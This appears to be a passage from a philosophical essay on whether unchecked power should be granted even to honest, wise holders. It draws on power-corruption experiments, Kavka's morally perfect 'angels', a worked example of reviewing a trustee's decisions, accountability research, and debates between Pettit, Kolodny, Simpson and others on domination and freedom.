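Observing real leaders won't settle whether Acton was right, because corrupt people may be the ones who seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first study, they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision that set the payouts for the leader and some followers in the same room, who had no say.

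A leader could keep the default split, give up 10 points so that followers gained 20, or take 50 extra points and make followers lose 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, to take 150 extra points and make followers lose 180. Leaders had either one follower or three. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose to take extra points.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
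| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In a second study, 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked all the participants what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% endorsed taking the extra points, and everyone heard this result. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten rounds they got the fourth option as well.

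Among the leaders who had called taking the extra points irresponsible, 47% of those with little power never took them in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. If the extra power made nobody behave better, it led more than half of those who would otherwise have kept to their own standard to break it at least once. Power had a standardised effect of 0.54 on the growth in selfish choices, or 0.30 once the model included personality and hormones. The effect was more than twice as strong among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low.

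Honesty gave less protection than the experimenters expected. Leaders who had scored higher on an honesty questionnaire some weeks earlier took extra points less often at the start, but giving them more power worsened their behaviour at about the same rate as everyone else's. This suggests that a grantor who finds an honest holder still has reason to worry.

Larger gains and more widely spread losses explain Bendahan and colleagues' results more simply than their own theory that power protects people from the discomfort of breaking a social norm. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, so someone who would turn down 50 points might accept 150 without having changed. Adding followers spread the same loss over more people, so three lost 20 points each instead of one losing 60. A leader who disliked badly hurting any one person would find this easier. In the second study, the estimated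 probability of taking extra points in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20% to 25% when leaders got more followers, which could easily be due to chance. It rose to 39% when they got the more lucrative option.

The two explanations have much the same consequence for a grantor. A treasurer who is honest with a small budget may steal from a large one because power has changed him, or because he was always willing to steal if the sum was large enough. In both cases, his record with the small budget is a poor guide to how he will handle the large one. The second study is also relevant to the possibility that the holder was never well motivated, since 53% of the leaders with little power broke their own standard too.

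### Whether power corrupts or reveals

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues think the effect of power depends on who has it. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), they measured people's *moral identity*, which is how important qualities such as fairness and compassion are to their sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates then wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but nobody would win if the students together took too many.

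Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. The researchers also surveyed 173 working adults. Among those with a weak moral identity, more assertive adults were more likely to admit to having cheated their employer in the past week, while among those with a strong moral identity, more assertive adults were less likely to admit it.

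If this is right, power mostly lets people act on motives they already had. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review by Sturm and Antonakis, gives a similar explanation of why power sometimes does good and sometimes harm. But the student experiment is weak evidence. It had 102 students, only about 25 for each combination of essay and moral identity, and a student who took few points might have been worried about emptying the pool rather than generous. A family also couldn't easily use the finding to choose a trustee, because the researchers measured moral identity by asking people how much they cared about being fair, and a dishonest candidate would know what to answer.

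The students also had no power and only remembered having it, a technique psychologists call *priming*. Bendahan and colleagues object that priming may lead people to behave as they think the experimenter expects. Its record in replications is also discouraging. *Many Labs 3*, a 2016 project that repeated ten published findings with more than 3,000 people, tested the well-known claim that remembering power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view, and did not find the effect. DeCelles and colleagues measured a different outcome, but the failed replication is a reason to trust small priming studies less.

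The same caution applies to a result reported in Nautilus magazine, in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less selfish.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, returned to real payouts and, like Bendahan and colleagues, varied the number of followers and options. They found suggestive evidence that power over more people makes leaders more selfish by weakening their reasoning from moral principles. Another group, summarising its work in *Powerful People And Moral Decisions* (Science Trends), found no such decline. Powerful people both deliberated more and followed moral rules more, and the two tendencies cancelled out in their decisions. But the dilemmas were imaginary, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, and nobody stood to gain anything from them.

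The studies with real money deserve more weight, and they suggest that some people who behave well with little power behave worse with more. We don't know how many would do so in a real office, but even a modest number would matter to the family. Suppose the family has seen enough unwatched conduct to be 99% sure that a trustee is honest now, but one honest person in five would turn dishonest with control of the whole fund. The family should then be about 79% sure that the trustee would stay honest with that control, which is below the 90% it needs.

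### Whether character predicts conduct at all

The philosopher John Doris questions whether grantors should be looking for honest people at all. In *Lack of Character* (2002), he argued that broad traits such as honesty and compassion predict conduct poorly, and that small features of a situation often matter more, a view called *situationism*. Some of his evidence comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who were dishonest in one kind of test were only slightly more likely to be dishonest in another. The average correlation was about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Doris accepts that people have stable habits but thinks they are narrow, so a clerk might be reliably honest about cash but not about expenses.

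Defenders of virtue, such as Rachana Kamtekar and Julia Annas, reply that honesty involves understanding what matters in each situation, rather than a habit of doing the same thing everywhere. They add that few people fully achieve it, so an experiment on ordinary people can't show that it doesn't exist. This may well save the idea of virtue, but it doesn't help a grantor much, because if real honesty is rare, most candidates lack it.

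The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that one act predicts another badly, but an average over many acts is fairly stable. If single tests correlate with each other at 0.23, the average of nine tests should correlate at about 0.73 with the average of nine others. So a grantor can learn something about a person's general honesty if she sees that person in enough different situations.

However, someone who grants unchecked power cares about how the holder will behave in one new situation, and the same nine tests would have a correlation of only about 0.41 with a single new test. The family's ten quarterly reports are weaker evidence than those nine tests, because they all test whether the trustee behaves well when he knows the accountant is coming. The family would learn more by also finding out whether he repaid a loan that the lender had forgotten, and how he treated employees who could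 not safely complain.

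## Judging what the holder can know

Suppose the family has found an honest trustee. He repaid the forgotten loan, treated his employees well, and would never steal from the child. He could still lose her money by making a bad decision about what to do with it.

A well-meaning holder of power may still do harm because he has his facts wrong. In *Why not anarchism?*, Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman imagine someone who answers the door to a severely dehydrated stranger and hands over a bottle marked "water". The manufacturer had filled it with clear poison by mistake, and the stranger dies. A kinder host would have handed over the same bottle, because he would not have known about the poison either.

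The trustee may also misread what the child wants, and save her income for a house when she would rather spend it on training as a vet. Or he may be mistaken about what is good for her. The trustee who seemed to want to limit Paula Armitage's income could have sincerely believed that unearned money spoils young people.

Thinking it over again won't reliably expose these mistakes, because he would be checking his beliefs against one another. Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, notes that a belief can fit all of a person's evidence and still be biased, if his motives affected which evidence he gathered. A trustee who loves farming might read a lot about farmland and very little about shares. Buying another field would then fit everything he had read, and rechecking his reasoning might not show him what was missing.

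The family can test his judgement better than he can, by comparing his decisions with how they turned out. Suppose the family starts out thinking there is an even chance that he is right 97% of the time or only 80% of the time. Twenty correct decisions in a row would make it about 98% sure that the higher figure was the true one. This test works only if someone can tell which decisions were correct. The sale price of a field shows whether he valued it properly, and the child can eventually say what she wanted. But if he is wrong about what a good life for her would be, there may be no result that he and his critics would both accept as proof.

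### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a child's trustee is honest and makes the right decision 80% of the time. If a good decision is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −5, each decision is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average. The child would be better off if the trustee did nothing, even though he means well and is usually right.

Now suppose reviewers look at each decision before it takes effect. They stop 60% of the errors but also block 10% of the good decisions, and a blocked decision is worth 0. The good decisions that get through add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the errors that get through subtract 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, so each decision is now worth 0.32 on average.

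The reviewers lose the child 0.08 in good decisions and save her 0.12 for each unit of harm that an error does. Review therefore leaves her worse off when an error does less than 0.08/0.12, or about 0.67, units of harm. If an error does more than 9 units of harm, even the reviewed trustee does more harm than good.

| Cost of an error | Value without review | Value with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
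| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.68 | Delegate without review |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | Delegate with review |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.32 | Delegate with review |
| 10 | −1.20 | −0.08 | Don't delegate |

When an error loses the child 5, the trustee would have to be right about 97% of the time to do better without the reviewers. He might sincerely believe that he is right 99% of the time. He would then calculate that the reviewers reduced the value of his decisions from 0.94 to 0.87, and he would honestly advise the family to get rid of them. Following his advice would lose the child 0.52 per decision. The family therefore can't rely on his opinion of his own judgement, even if it is certain that he isn't lying.

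The reviewers also have to notice things the trustee doesn't. If they rely on his surveyor, they may approve every overpriced field while still blocking some good purchases that look unusual. If they stopped none of the errors and 10% of the good decisions, each decision would be worth −0.28, which is worse than having no reviewers. If they still blocked 10% of the good decisions, they would have to stop at least 28% of the errors before the trustee's power was worth having.

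### Kavka's angels

In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Kavka disagreed. His angels are morally perfect people with ordinary human limits, so they never act from bad motives but can still make mistakes. He defines a government as a group that claims the sole right to use force in a society and is strong enough to enforce that claim. He asked whether angels would need to be governed, which is a different question from how much power an angel could safely have over other people.

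He begins from the fact that angels would disagree even if none of them were selfish or dishonest. They might disagree about how far a moral principle extends, what a moral term means, or how a principle applies to a particular case.

He then argues that goodwill wouldn't always settle these disagreements, because an angel who values compromise may value something else more. For example, an angel who believes that farmers are murdering animals may think it wrong to agree to half as many murders for the sake of peace.

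Kavka also expects the habit of compromise to die out. He uses the term *uncompromiser* for someone who will settle a dispute only on her own terms. She gets her way whenever she meets a compromiser, and he assumes that successful dispositions tend to spread, perhaps because people copy those who succeed or because those who succeed control how newcomers are educated. He thinks angels could become uncompromisers without doing anything immoral, because there is more than one way to be an angel. Eventually uncompromisers mostly meet each other, and their disputes never end.

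Kavka adapted this model from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, in which birds that accept help without returning it drive out birds that help everyone. Dawkins also described birds that hold grudges against cheats, which correspond to the avengers in Kavka's model. Kavka allows that a population might instead settle into being mostly avengers, or switch between the two states over a very long time.

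Kavka calls the decline of compromise "inevitable", but that depends on how bad a deadlock is. Suppose getting your way is worth 10, splitting the difference is worth 5, and giving in is worth 0. If a deadlock is worth 1 to each side, refusing to compromise always does better, and uncompromisers take over completely. If a deadlock is worth -5 to each side, uncompromisers stop spreading once they make up half the population, because they run into each other too often. The argument therefore works best for disputes in which people would rather have a stalemate than give in, which is true of some moral disputes but not of most quarrels about fences.

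Finally, he argues that a government could end the disputes by enforcing a settlement. The threat of punishment would give even a stubborn angel a reason to yield. Each side could also count on getting the parts of the compromise it liked, because the other would have to keep to the terms.

### Could angels manage without a state?

Brennan and Freiman doubt that uncompromisers are angels. A good person who realised that others would have to create a state to restrain her would take this as strong evidence that she was behaving badly, and would stop.

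They also think good people could settle disputes privately. If your neighbour's woodworking disturbs your naps, you could pay her to take up oil painting. If she values woodworking more than you value your naps, she'll turn you down, which also settles the dispute. Baseball players and their teams take disagreements about pay to private arbitrators.

Kavka anticipated the suggestion of arbitration. If obeying the arbitrator is voluntary, an angel who cares more about something else than about keeping promises will refuse to sign up, or will break her word when enough is at stake. If someone forces her to obey, the arbitrator is in effect a government.

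Brennan and Freiman have a better answer to the problem of assurance, at least where people want the same thing and only doubt that others will pay for it. Suppose a project needs $100,000, and an organiser asks people for $100 each. If too few contribute, she returns everyone's money with a $10 bonus, so nobody can lose $100 on a project that fails for lack of support. The organiser might run off with the money, but Brennan and Freiman point out that voters face similar risks. A voter who spends weeks studying the candidates can't be sure that other voters will do the same, or that the winner will keep his promises.

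Their strongest argument is that a state might make moral disputes worse. The zealots it was meant to restrain would be especially eager to control it, if only to stop their opponents from doing so. Suppose two parties hold an election to settle a moral dispute. If the losers would accept the result peacefully, Brennan and Freiman see no reason why they wouldn't accept a vote held without a state. If the losers wouldn't accept the result, the election may end in violence. Without a state to fight over, the two sides might keep apart.

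This leaves out the people Kavka had in mind, who would defy a vote they had lost if nobody enforced it but would obey a government that could punish them. Separation also suits some disputes better than others. Two groups that want different schools can each build one, but someone who thinks her neighbours are murdering animals objects to leaving them alone.

Brennan and Freiman admit that the predictions on both sides are speculative. They argue that a tie should go to the arrangement without a state, because threatening people with violence is wrong unless there is a good enough reason. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but it doesn't show that the two sides are tied.

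*Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a blog post that defends the same position, mentions an exception. If a supervillain made 95% of people believe that everyone else was a murderer who had to die immediately, the other 5% might have to form a state to stop the killing. The post dismisses this case because it is bizarre. But the killers are blameless, so accepting the example means conceding that false beliefs alone could make good people dangerous enough to justify force. The remaining disagreement is about how much harm more ordinary mistakes would do.

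Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, takes a position between the two. He imagines people who are committed to justice, good at moral reasoning and free from weakness of will. A deliberative body publishes rules about property and revises them when people object. Once most people follow the rules, everyone has a strong reason to do so, because the society needs a single system. Someone who would be richer under different rules can't use that as an excuse to disobey, since otherwise no property rules could bind everyone. Hughes concludes that the rules are binding law even though nobody threatens to enforce them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz similarly thought that even virtuous beings would need law to coordinate what they do, an idea that Lukina traces back to Thomas Aquinas in *Angels, Demons, Us*.

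### From angelic citizens to angelic rulers

Madison also claimed that if angels governed us, their government would need no controls. Kavka rejected this too, but left his reasons for a book he was planning, *Governing Angels*. Anyone applying his argument about citizens to rulers has to work out which parts still hold.

Two angels could honestly disagree about whether to go to war. They couldn't both be right, and putting one of them in office wouldn't make her more likely to be right. John Stuart Mill observed that a good despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good.

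If uncompromisers win disputes by refusing to give way, they may also be more likely to win office, and the angel who ends up in charge may be one of the least willing to consider that she is wrong. This is a guess about how angels would compete for power, and voters who valued modesty could prevent that outcome.

The argument for enforcement could support the ruler against her overseers. If angels need someone to make the final decision in their disputes, so do a ruler and her overseers, and Hobbes would have given that power to the ruler. Kavka's argument about citizens doesn't establish who should have it.

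The example of the trustee supports letting the overseers block her decisions when errors would do serious harm, provided they stop enough errors to make up for the good decisions they also block. It doesn't support letting them govern in her place, because nobody would then be there to stop their own errors. The argument also holds only if doing nothing is safe, which it wouldn't be during an invasion.

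An angelic ruler might not need the threat of punishment. Hughes points out that the law binds United States Supreme Court justices when they decide cases, although they face no sanction for failing to follow it. An angel could obey a veto in the same way. But an uncompromising angel might defy it because she thinks something more important than her promise is at stake, which is the reason Kavka gives in the case of arbitration. A grantor who can't tell which kind of angel she has would be safer with a veto that works without the ruler's cooperation, such as one where the treasury won't release money until the overseers sign.

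### How having to explain a decision affects it

The calculation about reviewers assumed that the trustee would be right 80% of the time whether or not anyone reviewed his decisions. But people may think differently when they expect to have to justify themselves to others, which is roughly what psychologists mean by accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability reduces some biases, has no effect on others and makes some worse.

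"Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) concludes that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their judgment to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result.

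It matters when people learn that they will have to explain a judgement, because those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they decided. In an experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't expect to explain their judgement gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, and so did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to. The order of the evidence made no such difference to people who knew beforehand.

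People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. They may do this even when their jobs are not at risk, whereas a holder who panders goes against his own better information to keep office. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found something similar in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead the staff to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to.

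Conformity could undo the benefit of reviewing the trustee's decisions. Suppose he starts choosing what he thinks the reviewers will like, and is right 75% of the time instead of 80%. The reviewers would make most of the same errors themselves, so they stop only 10% of his, though they no longer block any good decisions. Each decision is then worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.9 × 5, or about −0.38, compared with −0.2 if nobody reviewed him. If having to explain himself instead made him careful enough to be right 85% of the time, the original reviewers would raise the value of each decision to about 0.47. So the family should tell him at the start that it will ask for his reasons, and the reviewers should not tell him which investments they prefer.

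More careful thought doesn't always lead to better judgement. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who expected to justify their predictions used a wider range of information, including details irrelevant to those predictions. Hall (2015) lists other studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed employee evaluations. A trustee who has to write a long report may give weight to irrelevant facts simply because he has collected them.

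The advice to ask about reasoning rather than results also has limits. In 2017, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people.

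One likely explanation is that forecasters in a tournament soon find out whether they were right and can learn from it. The family could judge a trustee's yearly crop sales by their results. But it may take twenty years to see whether he was right to keep a field for the child, and until then the family would have to judge that decision mainly by his reasons.

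## Deciding whether a good and wise holder still needs oversight

So far the family has had reason to watch its trustee because he might be dishonest or make mistakes. Neither reason would apply if the family knew for certain that he would manage the child's money honestly and wisely for as long as he had it. Plato denied that anyone like this exists, and Kavka's angels were good people who still got things wrong, so this is only a thought experiment. But it can show whether doubt about the holder is the only reason for oversight.

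If only money matters, the family should dismiss the accountant. The trustee adds £10,000 to the fund when left alone and £9,000 when she checks him, and she has no bad dealings to reverse.

### Aristotle's exceptional ruler

Aristotle reached a similar conclusion about kings in Book 3 of the *Politics*, but he argued from justice. He thought an office should go to whoever is best at the work, just as the best flute should go to the best player, not the one from the best family. In most cities many people have comparable claims to office, so they should take turns at ruling and being ruled. But he also imagined someone whose virtue and political ability were beyond comparison with everyone else's. He likened this person to "a God among men" and thought laws would not apply to them, because laws are for equals.

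Greek democracies sometimes exiled people who had become too powerful, a practice called ostracism. Aristotle saw some justice in using it against people with too much wealth or too many followers. But he thought it would be unjust to use it against someone of exceptional virtue, and that ruling such a person would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concluded that everyone should instead gladly obey him as king for life.

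Few candidates would qualify, because the king has to outclass all the other citizens together. Aristotle thought that ordinary people deciding as a group could often judge better than one excellent man, much as a feast is better when many people bring food. He also thought a king would probably pass his power to his children even if they were worthless, so even a perfect king might leave a bad successor.

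The argument also moves too quickly from deserving an office to deserving one without limits. The best player should have the best flute, but his neighbours may still ask him not to play at night. Aristotle could reply that the king never misuses his power, so interfering with him would only make things worse. This reply appeals to results, as does the philosopher Richard Arneson. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that the right arrangement is whichever one produces the best results. On this view, a ruler who is certain to govern well needs no oversight unless oversight does some good besides preventing misrule.

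### What a good despot does to his subjects

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill thought a good despot would fail even if judged by results. People had long said that despotism would be the best form of government if they could be sure of a good despot, which Mill called a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He was willing to suppose that the despot would make good laws and appoint honest judges, but he asked what would become of the people he ruled.

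His argument starts from the fact that people have little reason to form opinions on public affairs if those opinions can have no effect. A few scholars will think about politics for its own sake, but most people won't. People with nothing to do for their country also stop caring about it, and think only about their families and their own business. The best a moralist could then hope for would be "a flock of sheep innocently nibbling the grass side by side".

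The despot might try to keep his subjects active by allowing a free press and open debate. But sooner or later most of them would disagree with him. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he didn't, he would have to silence them or live with a conflict he would eventually lose. Mill concluded that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because he weakens people's energies more. His example was Augustus, the first Roman emperor, whose mild rule prepared the Romans for Tiberius, the second.

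Being certain that the despot is good doesn't answer this objection, because the damage comes from how well he manages without anyone's help. But the objection supports participation more than oversight. If a panel of judges could veto everything the despot did, he would have overseers, but his subjects would be just as passive unless they voted, sat on juries or ran their own towns. The objection also matters less for small grants of power. A trustee who manages one fund for a young woman won't make her passive, although one who still had to approve her everyday purchases when she was 35 might.

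Mill made a large exception for peoples he called barbarians. In *On Liberty* he accepted despotism over them, provided it aimed to improve them. He spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India. If despotism makes people passive, it seems a poor way to prepare them to govern themselves.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to command

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund agrees with Aristotle that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, which is more than many democrats would grant. But he denies that this gives those people the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor may be right that you need an operation, but she can't operate if you refuse.

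Estlund defines authority as the moral power to give people duties by telling them what to do. He thinks a ruler has it only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people can disagree about who is wise enough to rule, even when someone is. The wise person therefore has no authority over those who reasonably doubt his wisdom, unless he can offer them some other justification.

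The thought experiment weakens this argument, because nobody could reasonably doubt a ruler whose wisdom was certain and obvious to everyone. But if only the ruler and his friends knew how wise he was, everyone else could still ask what gave him the right to rule.

Estlund also thinks that someone can have authority over a person who refuses to accept it. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. She has authority over him even if he refuses to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. A defender of Aristotle might say that refusing a perfect king would also be wrong, but accepting the king would mean obeying him in everything for life, not just helping with one urgent task.

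The family's trustee can answer Estlund's question more easily, because the family appointed him. A king elected by a majority could not tell the people who voted against him that they had chosen him, so he would need to show why the majority's choice bound them too.

### The slave of a kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to an unchecked ruler even if everyone knew the ruler was good. Pettit defends *republicanism*, here meaning a tradition going back to ancient Rome that treats freedom as having no master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces most recent work on domination to the revival of this tradition by Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner.

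Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about politics. At election time the employer lets her say whatever she likes. She speaks without interference, but only because the employer is willing to allow it.

*Interference* here means removing one of someone's options, replacing it with a different one (for instance by adding a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. *Domination* means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master is in the worker's position in nearly everything he does. A kind master uses his power differently from a cruel one but has just as much of it, so the slave has a good deal of latitude but no freedom. The subjects of a good but unchecked king are in much the same position.

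Pettit mainly wants people protected from power over their *basic liberties*, the choices they need to make for themselves to flourish in their society, such as what to say, whom to associate with and where to live. People have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone who could interfere in those choices. A trustee who only decides how to invest one fund may pass this test, but one who could cut off the child's income whenever he disliked her friends would probably fail it, even if we knew he would never do it.

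People can also accept interference that they control. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) retells Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet. She promises to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she refuses to hand it over tonight, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions. By the same reasoning, citizens may be freer under a government that taxes them and answers to them than under an unchecked king who leaves them alone.

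In the family's calculation, domination is a harm of unchecked power, *D*, that stays the same however reliable the holder is. If the trustee is certain to be good and the accountant would remove the domination completely, the family should keep the accountant whenever avoiding *D* is worth more than the £1,000 she costs. Pettit offers no way to give *D* a monetary value. The family could ask whether the child would give up £1,000 to stop depending on the trustee's goodwill, and for a single investment fund the child might well say no.

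### Whether an unused power takes away freedom

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that a power nobody will use makes anyone less free. On their view, freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere. A real slave with a kind master is unfree because the master might change, and because the slave often has to flatter him to keep him kind. If the chance of interference were zero, the slave would lose no freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives alone, foraging and meditating. In Kramer's view, the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free.

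The disagreement is about which probability matters. Let *p* be the chance that a holder wants to interfere, and *r* the chance that he would succeed if he tried.

| Holder | *p* | *r* | Chance of interference (*p* × *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and unchecked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hostile and closely checked | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Carter and Kramer look at *p* × *r*, so they would choose the good ruler. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, want protections that make *r* as low as possible, however low *p* is. If domination is the only measure, people would be better off under the hostile ruler.

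Republicans can hold this view, absurd as it sounds, without preferring the hostile ruler overall. Lovett and Pettit agree that a slave may be better off with a kind master than a cruel one, and Pettit treats the probability of harm as a separate reason for concern. They claim only that the master's kindness does not make the slave free. Anyone who would still want a kind master to legally free his slaves already accepts part of this claim.

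Carter and Shnayderman (2019) make a different objection in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*. They respond to a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, which borrows from republicans the idea that the mere possibility of constraint takes away freedom. If that is right, they argue, nobody is free, because it is always possible that someone will constrain us.

Pettit answers a similar charge from Niko Kolodny by distinguishing power that someone has from power they might acquire. A king with an army can interfere with you now. Your neighbour might raise an army one day, but until then he doesn't dominate you, and you need to worry about him only as much as the risk warrants. The distinction is reasonable, and it is enough for the case of the kindly master, who already has his power.

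Some philosophers take positions between the two sides. Boccacci (2023) argues in *Domination and Freedom* that a benevolent master may leave the amount of a slave's freedom largely intact but still makes that freedom less valuable. If so, even a ruler who was certain to be good would do his subjects some harm. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, interprets republican freedom in terms of the risk of arbitrary interference and, in some circumstances, connects that risk to what people have good reason to believe. On this view, a ruler who posed no risk, and whose subjects had good reason to believe this, would seem to leave them free.

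### When the overseers are also masters

Simpson argues that oversight, which is supposed to free people from depending on a ruler's goodwill, makes them depend on someone else's instead. Pettit relies on citizens to control the state, because otherwise the state would dominate them. But citizens strong enough to stop a government are also strong enough to attack any one person if they act together.

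Simpson illustrates this with a slave who has three masters, any two of whom can control him together, but none alone. If one is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave plainly depends on the kind masters' goodwill, because he would suffer if either changed his mind. If all three are kind, two would have to change before he was in danger, but he still has reason to keep them happy. Simpson concludes that the slave is dominated in both cases.

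He gives a real example of people who might act together in this way. In rural India, upper-caste villagers have attacked Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system, for drawing water from a shared well. Suppose everyone in a village sincerely gives up caste prejudice. A Dalit can now use the well without worrying, but his neighbours could still overpower him if they acted together, and only their convictions stop them.

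Pettit could say that people who haven't organised themselves have no joint power. Simpson argues that citizens who haven't yet organised a revolt would then have no power over the state, and the state would dominate everyone. If unorganised citizens do have joint power, they can also use it against any individual. The problem would remain even in a community of saints. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue.

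If he is right, the subjects' dependence on a good king's goodwill isn't a decisive objection to the king, because they would depend on somebody under any arrangement. Overseers would still be useful if there were any doubt that the king would stay good. If each of three masters had an independent 5% chance of turning bad, the chance of at least two turning bad would be about 0.7%. So the slave would be much safer with three masters than with one, unless the one was certain to stay kind.

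Lovett and Pettit reply that people need more than enough strength to act as a team. They also need to know that they share a purpose and to know of a way to carry it out. Two of a jogger's neighbours might each want to mug her but be unable to do it alone. If neither knows that the other wants to, they can't do it together either, and asking around for an accomplice would be risky. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that they would back anyone who told a Black customer to leave, so they would dominate him even if nobody said a word.

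In a healthy democracy, citizens know that many others would join or support a protest against a government that broke the constitution, and civic groups are ready to organise one. They can't count on similar support for attacking a random neighbour, so Lovett and Pettit think citizens can control the state without dominating each other.

This is a good answer about strangers, but it works less well for the three masters, who could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might have good reason to fear them, but they attribute his fear to the chance that the masters will form a team, and say there is no domination until they can act as one. That distinction would matter little to the slave. Lovett and Pettit also expect other citizens to condemn anyone who tried to organise an attack on an individual. That protection works only while enough citizens disapprove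 of such attacks, which is close to the civic virtue that Simpson thinks we can't do without.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit gives another answer. He thinks citizens controlling a state are more like lifeguards, who have a limited set of plans for particular emergencies, than a town council, which can make a plan for whatever danger comes up. A constitution gives citizens ready-made ways to vote politicians out or challenge laws, but no plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together.

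Kolodny argued in 2023 that the people could harm someone just by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit replies that the people have no joint plan for doing that, but they may not need one. Drivers would have to coordinate to hunt down cyclists, whereas citizens can abandon an unpopular person by each deciding to stay home on the day of the protest.

It is also unclear how much control would be enough. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republicans describe the protection they require too vaguely for anyone to be certain whether it is possible. Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test". If the government decides to build a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think that you were unlucky, and that the system would have produced the same decision without any ill will from officials. The subjects of a perfectly good king could be sure he bore them no ill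 will, but only because of his character, and Pettit wants them to be able to rely on the system.

### Whether the problem is inferiority

Kolodny thinks Pettit picks the right examples but misunderstands what is wrong in them. In *Replies*, he calls concerns with domination "an unstable amalgam" that includes the wish to be safe from invasion. In his view, the slave's main complaint is that he ranks below another person.

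Kolodny argues that differences in power are less objectionable when they are brief, narrow or easy to escape. A trustee's power over one fund until the beneficiary turns 40 is at least narrow and temporary. A state's power over its citizens is neither, so its officials have to meet further conditions to avoid being anyone's superiors. They should use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own laws and be accountable to citizens, who should have equal opportunities to influence them.

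Pettit objects that Kolodny's account gives goodwill too large a role. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit thinks Kolodny would have to consider Nora's problem solved if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps even regretted his power. Pettit also says that officials might meet Kolodny's conditions without anyone making them. If so, a ruler who was certain to be good might need no outside check.

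This critic's reading fits some of the conditions better than others. A good king can decide for himself to act on impersonal reasons and obey his own laws, but listening to complaints doesn't make him accountable in Fearon's sense if nobody else can sanction or reward him. Kolodny allows that a state might not need to meet every condition, so he may be able to accept a good king. But a king who could ignore his critics whenever he liked would still seem to rank above them.

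### Two ways of being certain

A king might be certain to rule well because he will always choose to, or because he is unable to do anything else. Simpson notes that Pettit once counted an internal obstacle as a check if it disables someone as a phobia does. Some people are so afraid of snakes that they can't pick one up, however much they want to. A king who was equally unable to harm his subjects wouldn't dominate them, because he would lack the power to harm them at will. If he could harm them but never would, he would still dominate them, like the kindly master.

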